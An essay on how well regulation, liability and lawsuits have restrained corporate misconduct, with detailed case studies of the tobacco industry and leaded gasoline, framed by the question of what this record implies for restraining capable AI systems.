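# How well regulation, liability and litigation have contained corporate misconduct, and what that predicts for AI

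## How law restrains firms and how to judge whether it works

Companies exist to make money for their owners, and some ways of making it harm other people. A factory can save on disposal by dumping its waste in a river, and a manufacturer can keep selling a product after finding a danger in its own tests. Governments restrain such conduct with rules, inspections, lawsuits and prosecutions, which have a long and mixed record. Does that record justify confidence about restraining more capable optimizers, meaning systems, whether firms or AIs, that search for effective ways to reach a goal? Katja Grace (2022) raised this question in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which uses corporations to challenge the standard argument that superhuman AI would endanger humanity. She argued that corporations also have goals that differ from the public's and abilities far beyond any one person's,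 yet people have so far kept them more or less under control.

### The legal tools

Regulation consists of rules that a public agency sets and enforces, usually before harm occurs. According to a Lawfare article about the companies that build the most advanced AI, legislatures or agencies typically write safety standards, and officials then monitor companies and bring enforcement actions against those that fall short. Licensing is stricter because a company needs the agency's permission before it starts a risky activity.

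An agency can act on a danger before it causes harm. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) gives the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The agency can fine the firm for using the tank, or wait and fine it for the spill if the tank ruptures. Because most substandard tanks never rupture, a fine for using one can be much smaller than a fine for a spill and deter just as well. The firm is also more likely to be able to pay the smaller fine.

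Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm already caused, and victims usually enforce it by suing. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, distinguishes strict liability, under which an injurer pays for every accident it causes, from negligence, under which it pays only if it took less care than the standard the court sets. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. The choice of rule affects how much a firm produces as well as how carefully it works. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so its prices don't include their cost and it sells too much. When many people claim injury from the same product or conduct, their lawsuits are together called a mass tort.

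Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more in legal fees, court costs and litigants' time for every dollar that reaches a victim. Ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply, so he concludes that liability has to be justified largely by the incentive it creates to reduce risk. A large settlement is weak evidence of restraint because it shows that victims received money, but not that the prospect of paying made anyone more careful.

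Victims can sue only when they know who hurt them. Polinsky and Shavell argue that when victims do not know, or when finding out takes an investigation, society may have to rely on public investigators and prosecutors. Prosecutors can charge both the firm and its employees. A firm cannot be imprisoned, but it can be fined or barred from a market. In the same entry, Polinsky and Shavell justify imprisoning employees on the grounds that a firm can discipline them only with money, and an employee's assets may be worth far less than the harm he could cause.

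A gatekeeper is a private party, such as an auditor, whose approval a firm needs and who should withhold it when something is wrong. An auditor sees the company's books directly, which few government inspectors do, but the company also pays the auditor's fee. Insurers can play a similar role. In Shavell's analysis, an insurer that can observe how careful a firm is will set the premium accordingly, which gives the firm good reason to take proper care. If the insurer cannot observe this, it will typically cover only part of the loss, because a fully covered firm would grow careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) considers this role for insurers in the AI industry, and whether the leading AI companies will be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay, or shielded from paying, the full damages a court could award.

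### When rules made in advance do better than damages afterwards

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the standard account of how to choose between liability and regulation. It compares them on four points: whether the firm or the agency knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

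A firm usually knows its own product, and the cost of making it safer, better than any official does. This favors liability over regulation, because the threat of damages leaves the firm to decide how safe to make the product. Liability is also usually cheaper to run, because an agency has to check careful and careless firms alike, while a court hears only the cases in which somebody claims harm.

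The case for rules made in advance rests on the other two points. A firm that could not pay for the damage it might do has too little reason to prevent it, and a firm that expects no lawsuit has even less. Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, gives Shavell's reasons why victims fail to sue. The harm may be spread among so many victims that none has enough at stake. It may take years to appear, when the evidence is stale and the company perhaps gone. It may also be impossible to trace to its source, as when an illness looks natural or any of several firms might have caused it. Pollution and slow-acting health hazards often have all of these features. Shavell thought that practice broadly fitted his scheme, since governments regulate hazards to health and the environment heavily and leave the typical accident mostly to the courts.

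A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), sets out the comparison mathematically. A firm with assets *y* can spend money on care to lower the chance of an accident that would do harm *h*, and victims sue with probability *q*. Society would like the firm to weigh the cost of care against *h*, but under liability alone the firm weighs it against *q* times the smaller of *h* and *y*. Suppose a plant could do $1 billion of harm, its owner has $200 million, and there is an even chance of a lawsuit. The owner will then choose precautions as though the possible harm were $100 million, a tenth of the true figure.

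In the model, regulation fails because the agency cannot see each firm's circumstances, so it sets a single standard suited to a firm of average risk. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Regulation therefore works better than liability when lawsuits are rare, when firms' assets are small relative to the harm, or when firms are much alike. It is often best to use both, because the fear of damages pushes the more dangerous firms above the minimum standard, which lets the agency set it lower. But if the chance of a lawsuit (*q*) or the firm's assets (*y*) fall low enough, liability adds nothing to regulation. Shavell remarks that even large firms can often cause harm that is great relative to their assets.

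Sarel criticizes the argument for using both regulation and liability, pointing out that an agency may neglect its own job if it expects lawsuits to deter a producer. Adding liability could therefore weaken regulation. The 1983 model also assumes that the agency tries to minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions, and makes mistakes only because it lacks information. It leaves out regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules toward its own interest.

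Sarel also applied the four points to an AI product, using as his main example a lawyer who relies on ChatGPT and whose client is harmed as a result. Knowledge and running costs favored liability, as did ability to pay, provided the developer had enough money. Only the chance of escaping a lawsuit favored regulation. This result depends heavily on the size of the harm. A software company can compensate one client, but Sarel acknowledges that harm could grow quickly if it spread to the general public.

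### The deterrence condition

All of these tools, except refusing a license or a signature, work largely by threat, and economists have a simple way to judge whether a threat is big enough. Jeremy Bentham set out the essentials in the eighteenth century, and the modern version starts with Becker (1968), *Crime and punishment*. Becker treated law enforcement as a few choices: how much to spend on police and courts, which helps determine the chance of conviction, and how large a punishment to impose and in what form. In his theory, an offender compares what he stands to gain with the expected sanction, which is the sanction multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

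Lawsuits and prosecutions of companies can take many years, so the comparison needs a term for time. Misconduct pays when the gain exceeds the sanction multiplied by the chance of being sanctioned and discounted for delay:

G > p × S / (1 + r)^t

G is the gain, S is the sanction, p is the probability of the sanction, t is the delay in years and r is the yearly discount rate. Polinsky and Shavell apply discounting only to prison terms, where an offender cares less about the distant years of a sentence, but the same reasoning applies to monetary sanctions. A firm that will owe a dollar in ten years needs to set aside only about 46 cents today if it can invest the money at 8% a year.

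Suppose a firm can gain $100 million from misconduct and faces a one-in-three chance of a $400 million sanction. The expected sanction is $133 million, which is more than the gain, so the threat deters the firm. If a sanction of the same size and likelihood would come ten years after the gain, its expected value at a discount rate of 8% is only about $62 million, and the misconduct becomes profitable.

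The sanction stops deterring the firm much earlier, after a little under four years. To deter the firm again at ten years, a court would have to raise the sanction to about $650 million, or enforcers would have to raise the chance of it from one in three to better than one in two. The example also understates the effect of delay, because it treats the gain as a single sum received at the start. Where misconduct earns money every year until somebody stops it, delay increases the gain as well as reducing the present value of the sanction.

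Court errors also weaken deterrence. Clearing guilty firms lowers the expected sanction for offending, and punishing innocent ones raises the expected sanction for obeying the law. Polinsky and Shavell show that deterrence depends on the difference between these two expected sanctions, which shrinks by the sum of the two error rates. Suppose the one-in-three chance in the example without delay is the chance of coming before a court, and the court gets 15% of guilty firms and 15% of innocent firms wrong. The difference is then 30% smaller, about $93 million, and the misconduct is profitable after all. They argue that settlements also weaken deterrence, because a defendant settles only if doing so lowers the burden he expects to bear. A state can offset this by raising sanctions across the board.

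Firms respond to the chance of a sanction as their managers perceive it, so an agency that doubles its inspections may see no change in conduct until companies notice. People inside firms also obey the law for reasons that the formula leaves out, such as guilt or the disapproval of colleagues. Polinsky and Shavell accept that such norms help control conduct, but they expect a large private gain to outweigh them, and the gain is usually large in the cases that matter here.

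Under this theory, the best policy allows some misconduct. In the simplest version, where the chance of detection is fixed, the best fine is the harm divided by that chance. If an act does $150 million of harm and has a one-in-three chance of being detected, the fine should be $450 million. The expected fine is then $150 million, so a firm that would gain $100 million holds back, while one that would gain $200 million goes ahead and, on this way of counting, should. Becker added that a government can save money on policing by raising the fine as far as it will go and lowering the chance of detection, which keeps the expected sanction the same. Because policing costs money, the best policy also leaves some acts undeterred even though their harm exceeds the firm's gain.

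Several things limit how far a government can take that advice. Offenders can pay only as much as they have, and a very high fine for a minor offense strikes people as unfair. And if every offense carries the maximum penalty, a firm that has already decided to release a little of a pollutant into a river has no reason not to release more.

### Four yardsticks

Some misconduct can therefore occur even when the law works as well as it can, so a scandal does not prove that the law failed. Judging how well the law has restrained firms requires measures that apply to firms as different as a tobacco company and an accounting firm.

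**Delay** is the number of years between the first documented warning and a binding restraint that reduced the harm. The second date is easy to set too early, because a law or verdict may come long before the harm declines.

The **share of misconduct caught** corresponds to p in the formula. It is the hardest of the four to measure because undetected offenses aren't recorded, so researchers have to estimate the total from indirect evidence. Convictions can rise because enforcement improved or because misconduct increased.

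**Sanction relative to gain** is the measure to use instead of the headline penalty. A $400 million penalty is four times the gain in the example above, but a fifth of the gain for a firm that made $2 billion from its misconduct. If the chance of being caught is one in three, misconduct becomes unprofitable only when the penalty exceeds three times the gain, or about six and a half times if the penalty comes ten years later.

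**Change in behavior afterwards** is the check on the other measures. A firm may pay a penalty and continue the misconduct, or replace one harmful practice with another, and its competitors may or may not be deterred. Even when conduct improves, showing that the sanction was the cause requires a comparison with firms that faced no such sanction, because prices, technology and public opinion also change what companies do.

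All evidence on how well law restrains firms has a selection problem, because failures of law become famous while misconduct that a firm considered but abandoned for fear of the consequences leaves no trace. Notorious cases can therefore show how the law fails to restrain firms, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

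## The case of tobacco

One of the most notorious of these failures involved the cigarette industry. It is also the best documented, because lawsuits eventually forced the companies to hand over millions of internal papers. But adult smoking in the United States has fallen by more than three quarters since the 1960s. People therefore cite this history both as evidence that the law fails against a determined industry and as evidence that it eventually succeeds.

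### The warning and the companies' response

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The first solid evidence came in 1950, when medical journals published large studies comparing the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other people.

In December 1953 the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a joint reply. According to the Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief that summarizes what the courts later found, the companies agreed that none would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than a rival's. On January 4, 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country, saying that they did not believe their products were harmful and promising to pay for independent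 research. By then the companies had already documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke.

The agreement not to compete on safety deprived smokers of an ordinary source of information about the dangers of cigarettes. A company with a safer cigarette has good reason to advertise it, and in doing so it tells smokers that other brands are dangerous. Executives on the board of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's main lobbying and publicity body, later warned each other that the whole industry would be vulnerable if any company advertised in its own interest.

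For more than forty years the tobacco companies maintained that the link between smoking and disease was an "open question". During the first ten years they could point to real disagreement. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), federal judge Kessler found that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she also found that the companies' denials were false from the 1950s on, because their own staff had recognized the link.

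Congress responded to the 1964 report with a mild law, passed in 1965, that required every pack from January 1966 to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The law also barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on the pack. Cigarette advertisements disappeared from radio and television in 1971. Most of the free airtime that broadcasters had been required to give anti-smoking messages disappeared with them, and cigarette sales rose for a while.

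### How the companies kept winning

John Hill, the head of a large public relations firm, persuaded the tobacco executives that funding science would serve them better than attacking it. In 1954 they set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund skeptics and keep the controversy alive. They did not need to prove that cigarettes were safe. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the strategy would "give smokers a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". Doubt about the science also gave legislators a reason to wait and jurors a reason to side with the company. The strategy was cheap for the companies, which paid the Tobacco Institute a little over $600 million across four decades, or about $15 million a year.

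When researchers began to study second-hand smoke in the 1970s, the industry reused the method. It created the Center for Indoor Air Research, which published influential papers that did not disclose the industry connection. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris delayed a federal risk assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, using a strategy it called "sand in the gears".

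Company lawyers ran part of the research through "special projects" at the Council and accounts that law firms managed. They chose studies likely to produce favorable results, and the companies then cited the scientists as though they were disinterested. Involving lawyers also let the companies claim attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with its lawyers out of court. In a passage reprinted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, Kessler wrote that the lawyers "devised and carried out document destruction policies" and made baseless claims of privilege.

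In court the companies argued that smokers had chosen to take the risk, and also that nobody had proved any risk. The two arguments were hard to reconcile, but a jury needed to accept only one. An internal Tobacco Institute memo, quoted in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because a company cannot defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. The industry routinely denied that nicotine was addictive through the 1980s, and Philip Morris made a partial concession only in 1997.

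Most plaintiffs never reached a jury. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* reports that of nearly 150 tobacco suits disposed of in the 1950s and 1960s, only about 10 or 15 ended in a verdict or ruling. In most of the others the plaintiff gave up. An article co-written by the law professor Richard Daynard quotes an outside lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, who said his side had won not by spending all of Reynolds' money but "by making that other son of ...". Fighting claims that would each be cheaper to settle pays off across many cases, because it discourages later plaintiffs and the lawyers who would have to finance them.

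The warning label also protected the companies in court. Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, sued in 1983 and died the next year. Her family continued the case, and in 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal labeling law blocked claims that a company had failed to warn smokers after 1969, though it left room for claims of fraud. Her family dropped the case soon afterwards. Congress had required the label to inform smokers, but it also blocked the most natural kind of lawsuit and strengthened the companies' argument that smokers knew the risks.

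Voluntary promises helped hold off regulators. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document written for a major British tobacco company. The document shows that the industry knew its voluntary codes on marketing and labeling did not work, and promoted them to avoid mandatory rules and gain access to ministers.

By the mid-1990s, The Independent reported, the tobacco companies had not paid "a dime in damages" after more than a thousand claims. The chance of a sanction was close to zero, so the size of the damages a court might in theory award hardly mattered for deterrence.

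### What changed in the 1990s

The first large batch of internal papers came from a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had sorted files for a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, copied thousands of pages, which reached journalists and academics in 1994. Researchers published the first studies of them in 1995. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, then testified and spoke on television about what its executives knew. The papers and his testimony were the evidence that a fraud claim needed after the Cipollone ruling.

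Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994, and most other states followed. Their attorneys general sought to recover what the states had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The defense that smokers had chosen to smoke worked less well against the states, which had made no such choice. Each state could also combine the costs of many patients in one claim, and the companies could not exhaust a state's resources as they had exhausted those of individual families.

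The industry's united front broke in March 1996, when Liggett, the smallest of the main companies, settled and agreed to help the plaintiffs. Some executives had feared that a company would act in its own interest in this way. Over two days, the other tobacco companies lost more than $7 billion in combined market value. Shares in Liggett's parent company rose by nearly 20%.

Once the states' suits survived early motions to dismiss, discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, gave the states access to files that no regulator had been able to demand. The settlements that followed made the papers public, and an archive at the University of California, San Francisco, now holds over 19 million industry documents.

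Discovery starts only after somebody has enough grounds to sue, which in this case took a leak, and it relies on the defendant to keep its files. The Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers violated a court order to preserve documents in the federal case. The judge barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million.

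Private plaintiffs also began to collect. Grady Carter, who smoked Lucky Strikes, brought the first case in which a tobacco company paid the verdict. In 1997 the companies settled with flight attendants made ill by cabin smoke, agreeing to put $300 million into a research foundation. In 2000 a Florida jury awarded $145 billion in punitive damages to the state's sick smokers. The Florida Supreme Court reversed the award and required the smokers to sue individually, but let them rely on the jury's findings that cigarettes were addictive and caused disease. About 8,000 sued. HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, an appendix to a US health department report, counts 71 verdicts for smokers and 34 for the companies by the end of 2013, so smokers won about two-thirds of these trials, in which the general facts were already settled.

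### The Master Settlement Agreement

In June 1997, the states and the companies first reached a broader deal that needed an act of Congress. The resulting bill, from Senator John McCain, failed in 1998. It would have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco and set aside $2.5 billion a year to prevent smoking. It would also have charged the companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30% in five years and 60% in ten. This penalty depended on how much young people smoked, so a company could not have escaped it by following only the letter of a marketing rule.

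In November 1998, the four largest tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. They agreed to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years, or a little over $8 billion a year. They also had to accept limits on marketing and close the Tobacco Institute and the industry's research bodies. The other four states, including Mississippi, had already settled separately.

Smokers paid most of the cost of the settlement. The annual payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so they act much like a tax on each pack. The leading companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed. The settlement was therefore a weaker punishment, because the owners who had profited from the deception bore only part of the cost. But the higher prices may have made it more effective as health policy. Economists usually estimate that a 10% rise in price reduces cigarette consumption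 by about 4%. A pack cost a little over $2 at the time, so an increase of 45 cents would have cut consumption by roughly 8%.

The states were free to spend the money as they liked. HHS reports that observers were most disappointed by how little of it went steadily into anti-smoking programs. New York, for example, sold bonds backed by its future payments and put $4.2 billion into its general budget in 2003. A state that has borrowed against cigarette sales loses money if people stop smoking quickly.

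### The racketeering judgment

The federal government filed its own suit in 1999. The court soon dismissed its claims for medical costs but let a civil case proceed under the racketeering law Congress had written for organized crime. After a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for fifty years to deceive the public about smoking. She did not accept every allegation, but she made more than 4,000 findings of fact, and the companies told the appeals court they were not challenging any of them.

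The sanction was very small compared with the misconduct the court found. The government first asked for $280 billion in past profits. In 2005 an appeals court held that the racketeering law allows only orders that prevent future violations, which ruled out taking past gains. According to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*, government lawyers then asked for $130 billion to help smokers quit, and later reduced their total demand to $14.5 billion. Kessler regretted that the appeals court had limited what she could order, and she ordered no payment of this kind. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", and required the companies to disclose marketing data and publish corrective statements about the dangers of smoking.

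Two weeks later the companies asked to keep using "light" and "low tar" outside the United States, and Kessler refused in 2007, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*. They contested the corrective statements for much longer. An order by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required each statement to begin by saying that the companies "deliberately deceived the American public", but the final version began by saying only that a court had ordered it. Newspapers and television networks ran the statements in 2017 and 2018, eleven years after the judgment, and by then newspapers had lost many of their readers. The order to display the statements in shops did not come until December 2022, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

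In 2009 the appeals court rejected the companies' argument that the 1998 settlement had made further fraud unlikely. It concluded that they "began to evade and at times even violate" the settlement's prohibitions almost immediately.

The FDA tried to claim authority over tobacco in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had none. Congress granted that authority in June 2009, using language from the failed McCain bill. The law gave tobacco companies and growers nonvoting seats on the agency's scientific advisory committee. *Compromise or Capitulation?* argued that the courts' findings of fraud were reason enough to keep the industry off the committee.

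Canada's litigation took about as long. Quebec smokers filed class actions in 1998 and won about C$15 billion in 2015. The companies lost their appeal in 2019 and then got court protection from their creditors, which halted the lawsuits against them for six years. In March 2025 an Ontario judge approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion, most of it for the provinces and territories and about C$4 billion for the Quebec smokers. The companies will pay much of the settlement out of future profits, so it depends on their continuing to sell cigarettes.

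### How far smoking fell, and why

In 1965, 42.4% of American adults smoked. The Surgeon General's report of 2000 put the figure at about a quarter, and noted that smoking among high school students had risen throughout the 1990s. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026) cites the latest federal survey results, 9.9% in 2024 and 9.1% in 2025. Part of the recent fall may be due to people switching to e-cigarettes, which about 7% of adults now use.

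Lawsuits cannot explain most of the first decline, because the companies were still winning them. The Surgeon General's warnings, taxes and changing attitudes are more likely causes. The smoking rate had been falling by about 1.5% of its level each year, but since 2000 it has fallen by about 4% a year. The settlement's price increase and marketing limits came just before this change, but so did a series of state tax increases and bans on smoking indoors, and the federal tax rose by 62 cents a pack in 2009. Fortune (2026) attributes the long decline to taxes, price increases, smoking bans, public education and the loss of social approval, but does not estimate how much each contributed. The public health expert Jeffrey Koplan wrote in 2004 that the size of the settlement's effect was "yet to be determined".

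Litigation probably contributed indirectly, by raising prices and discrediting an industry that had spent decades opposing taxes and bans. The documents also showed legislators that the industry had offered them voluntary programs to forestall legislation.

The claim that the industry defeated the law for forty years is right about liability and nearly right about federal regulation. The delay was 48 years from the 1950 studies to the 1998 settlement, or 34 if the count starts at the 1964 consensus. Counting from 1950 to the 1971 broadcast ban gives 21 years, but it is doubtful that the ban reduced smoking. Smoking killed more than 20 million Americans in the half century after 1964. The claim that law and taxes eventually cut smoking sharply is also right, but the measures with the best evidence behind them worked on smokers, by making cigarettes more expensive and harder to smoke in public.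 They did not depend on making deception unprofitable, which the courts never managed to do.

Some governments are now trying to end tobacco sales gradually by banning sales to younger generations for life. From January 1, 2027, shops in the United Kingdom may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009, even as adults (NHS, *What is the new law on tobacco*, 2024, since updated). The Maldives introduced a similar ban in November 2025, while New Zealand passed one in 2022 and repealed it before it took effect. The Irish Times' *New law could see young people barred from buying vapes and cigarettes* (2026) reports that Ireland's government is considering the idea, and a committee of the French National Assembly has adopted an amendment to introduce a ban. Bentley (2026) objects in *A new generation of the same old nicotine policy mistakes* that such bans restrict adults' freedom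 and ignore the failures of past prohibitions. The oldest people covered by the British law turn 18 on the day it takes effect, so its results will take years to appear in smoking figures.

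## The case of leaded gasoline

Leaded gasoline put a poison into the air that everybody breathed, including people who never owned a car, whereas smokers bought the cigarettes that harmed them. A federal agency forced the lead out about fifty years after public health experts first objected. Unlike in the case of cigarettes, lawsuits for damages had almost nothing to do with it.

An engine "knocks" when some of its fuel ignites at the wrong moment, which limits how far the engine can compress the fuel and therefore how efficient it can be. In 1921 a General Motors laboratory found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped the knock. Leaded gasoline went on sale early in 1923 under the brand name Ethyl. The word "lead" was not on the label, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998), a history of the dispute by a scientist who was involved in it.

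### The plants and the 1925 conference

The additive soon began poisoning workers at the three plants that made it. Needleman counts 13 to 15 known deaths and more than 300 men who became psychotic, some of whom tried to brush imaginary insects off their skin. Environmental Health News recounts that after the 1924 disaster at Standard Oil's plant in New Jersey, a company spokesman told reporters that "Nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest".

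The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and two weeks later the Surgeon General brought companies, unions and doctors together in Washington. He opened by saying that no federal law gave his service authority over the product, even if it proved harmful. Experts from Yale, Harvard and Columbia warned about lead in car exhaust, but they had little evidence. Most of the data came from the companies or from research they sponsored at the Bureau of Mines, according to Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*.

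A committee of seven experts reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline". It also warned that wider use might create a greater hazard than the one it had studied, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease, and it wanted the research to continue. The Public Health Service declined to fund more research and accepted the advice of Robert Kehoe, a doctor who worked for the industry, that the industry should fund it instead. Sales resumed in June 1926. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *'Gift of God'*, concluded that officials and scientists had come under pressure to minimize the hazard.

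The companies did adopt safety measures at the plants, partly to head off legislation, but nothing changed for children breathing exhaust on city streets. When a worker went mad after handling the additive, the harm was visible and the cause was obvious, and neither was true for the children.

### Kehoe's burden-of-proof rule

Kehoe had promised the conference that if anybody showed leaded gasoline to be an actual danger to the public, its distribution "will be discontinued from that moment". Until then, he argued, nobody should throw away such a useful product on the basis of opinion. Alan Loeb, whose research Nriagu draws on, called this the Kehoe rule, under which a product stays in use until its critics show that it causes harm.

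Such a rule has some merit, because nobody can prove that a substance is completely safe. A defender of leaded gasoline argued in 1975 that a society that restricted products out of ignorance would suffer immeasurably. But the rule protects the public only if somebody with enough money to find harm is looking for it. In this case, the companies could keep selling until harm was proved, and they also paid for the research. They built Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. Needleman writes that industry was virtually the only source of money for lead research for the next fifty years, and that most of it went to Kehoe. The lead industry had few independent findings to contend with, unlike the tobacco companies, which had to manufacture doubt about other people's research.

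Loeb pointed out that the companies could hardly lose, because they would have been right to sell lead if it proved harmless, and if it proved harmful, the proof would take decades while the public bore the harm. Nobody could have enforced Kehoe's promise in court, either.

Kehoe's results also made harm harder to prove. He concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body because he found it in workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle the additive and in villagers outside Mexico City. But both groups had been exposed to lead, the workers at the plant and the villagers through the pottery they ate from. He also held that young children did not develop lead poisoning at blood levels below about 80 micrograms per deciliter, whereas US health officials now recommend action at 3.5. By the early 1970s, more than 270,000 tons of lead went into American gasoline each year.

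### Patterson, Needleman and what they faced

Clair Patterson was a geochemist who measured lead isotopes to work out the age of the earth, and he kept finding far more lead in his samples than theory predicted. It came from the air, the water and the chemicals in his own laboratory. He built a laboratory clean enough to keep it out and measured lead in old Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and ancient mummies. In 1965 he published an estimate that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. If Patterson was right, Kehoe had never studied an unexposed person, and the level Kehoe called normal was typical but far above natural.

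Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publication because he thought it would display Patterson's ignorance. Both men testified before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee in 1966. Kehoe told Muskie that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". Patterson answered "Not if your purpose is to sell lead" when Muskie asked him whether it was logical to separate natural levels of lead from typical ones.

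According to Needleman, visitors from the Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents on the additive, offered Patterson research money in the hope of favorable results, but he refused it. The Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute then did not renew their contracts with him, and Patterson recalled in a letter decades later that some trustees of his university had tried to have him fired. In 1970 the National Research Council set up a panel on airborne lead that did not include Patterson but had Kehoe as a consultant.

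Patterson had shown that the exposure was unnatural, but not how much harm it did. Herbert Needleman, who wrote the history, supplied much of the evidence of harm in 1979. He measured lead in the teeth of children who had no symptoms of poisoning, and found that those with higher levels scored lower on IQ and language tests and behaved worse at school. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* reports that later studies in many places found much the same.

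DuPont, Ethyl and others attacked his work, and scientists paid by the industry accused him of misconduct, according to Monforton (2017). The National Institutes of Health and his university, Pittsburgh, investigated. The university's committee found no misconduct and considered his conclusions robust, but told him to correct his published account of some methods and share his data, according to Pitt Med, the medical school's magazine.

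### How regulation removed the lead

The first federal limits came six years before Needleman's study. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health" or if they would damage the devices that clean a car's exhaust. The second ground was much easier to establish and did not require proof that lead had hurt any children. Many new cars were about to carry catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so in January 1973 the agency ordered that one unleaded grade be on general sale by July 1974. Demand for leaded gasoline was bound to shrink as drivers replaced their old cars.

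The health rule took longer. EPA proposed one in 1972 and revised it in 1973, but reached a final decision only after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, won a court order requiring one within 30 days. The rule reduced lead in steps over five years. EPA (1973) estimated that it would cut lead per gallon by 60 to 65% and cost less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. The makers of the additive stood to lose much of their market, and they sued together with refiners.

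They argued that the agency had to prove actual, or at least probable, harm from gasoline lead "in and of itself". A panel of three judges threw out the rule in December 1974, with one dissent. In *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reversed the panel by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that people can be in danger before anyone is hurt, and that a small chance of grave harm can endanger them as much as a large chance of lesser harm. It also let the agency add gasoline lead to lead from other sources. For example, if food gives a child a blood lead level of 30 and air adds another 30, the total of 60 is dangerous even though neither amount might be dangerous alone.

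The majority wrote that it would not "demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where the evidence lies at the frontier of science. The agency still could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", but it could act on a significant risk. The ruling, which passed by a single vote, ended Kehoe's rule for gasoline.

In the 1980s EPA made further cuts cheaper by letting refiners trade lead allowances. A refiner that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference to one that found lead harder to replace or, from 1985, save it for later. The agency then lowered the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.1 at the start of 1986. It estimated that year's benefits at about three times the cost of roughly $600 million, without counting any benefits from lower blood pressure. According to the Ohio History Connection, an amended Clean Air Act required service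 stations to stop selling leaded gasoline by the end of 1995, so the ban on road fuel took effect in 1996.

The 1976 decision that let the limits stand came after a delay of 53 years, counting from the first objections around the time sales began in 1923, or 11 years, counting from Patterson's paper.

### Why victims could not sue

In a case that was not about damages, the D.C. Circuit described the main obstacle to a damages claim, which is that nobody can tell whether lead in the blood came from gasoline, paint or food. A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant's product more likely than not caused his injury. A child with a low test score might have swallowed flakes of old paint, or might have scored badly without any lead exposure. IQ scores are usually scaled so that about a third of people fall more than 15 points from the average, so a five-point loss can't be detected in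 one child, even though it shows clearly in the average of thousands. The lead in a city's air also came from many refiners' gasoline, which made it hard to trace an injury to any one of them.

People harmed by leaded gasoline usually did not know it, whereas a smoker with lung cancer had a disease that is rare among people who never smoked and knew which brands he had bought. The threat of damages therefore restrained the makers of leaded gasoline no more than it restrained the tobacco companies before the 1990s. EPA could act because it needed to show only a risk to the population as a whole.

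### What the lead did

In a survey from 1976 to 1980, nearly 80% of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, and virtually all had more than 5, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. Among children born from 2011 to 2015, 1.4% had more than 5, according to *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022). That paper also estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 per person. People born from 1966 to 1970 had lost the most, 5.9 points on average.

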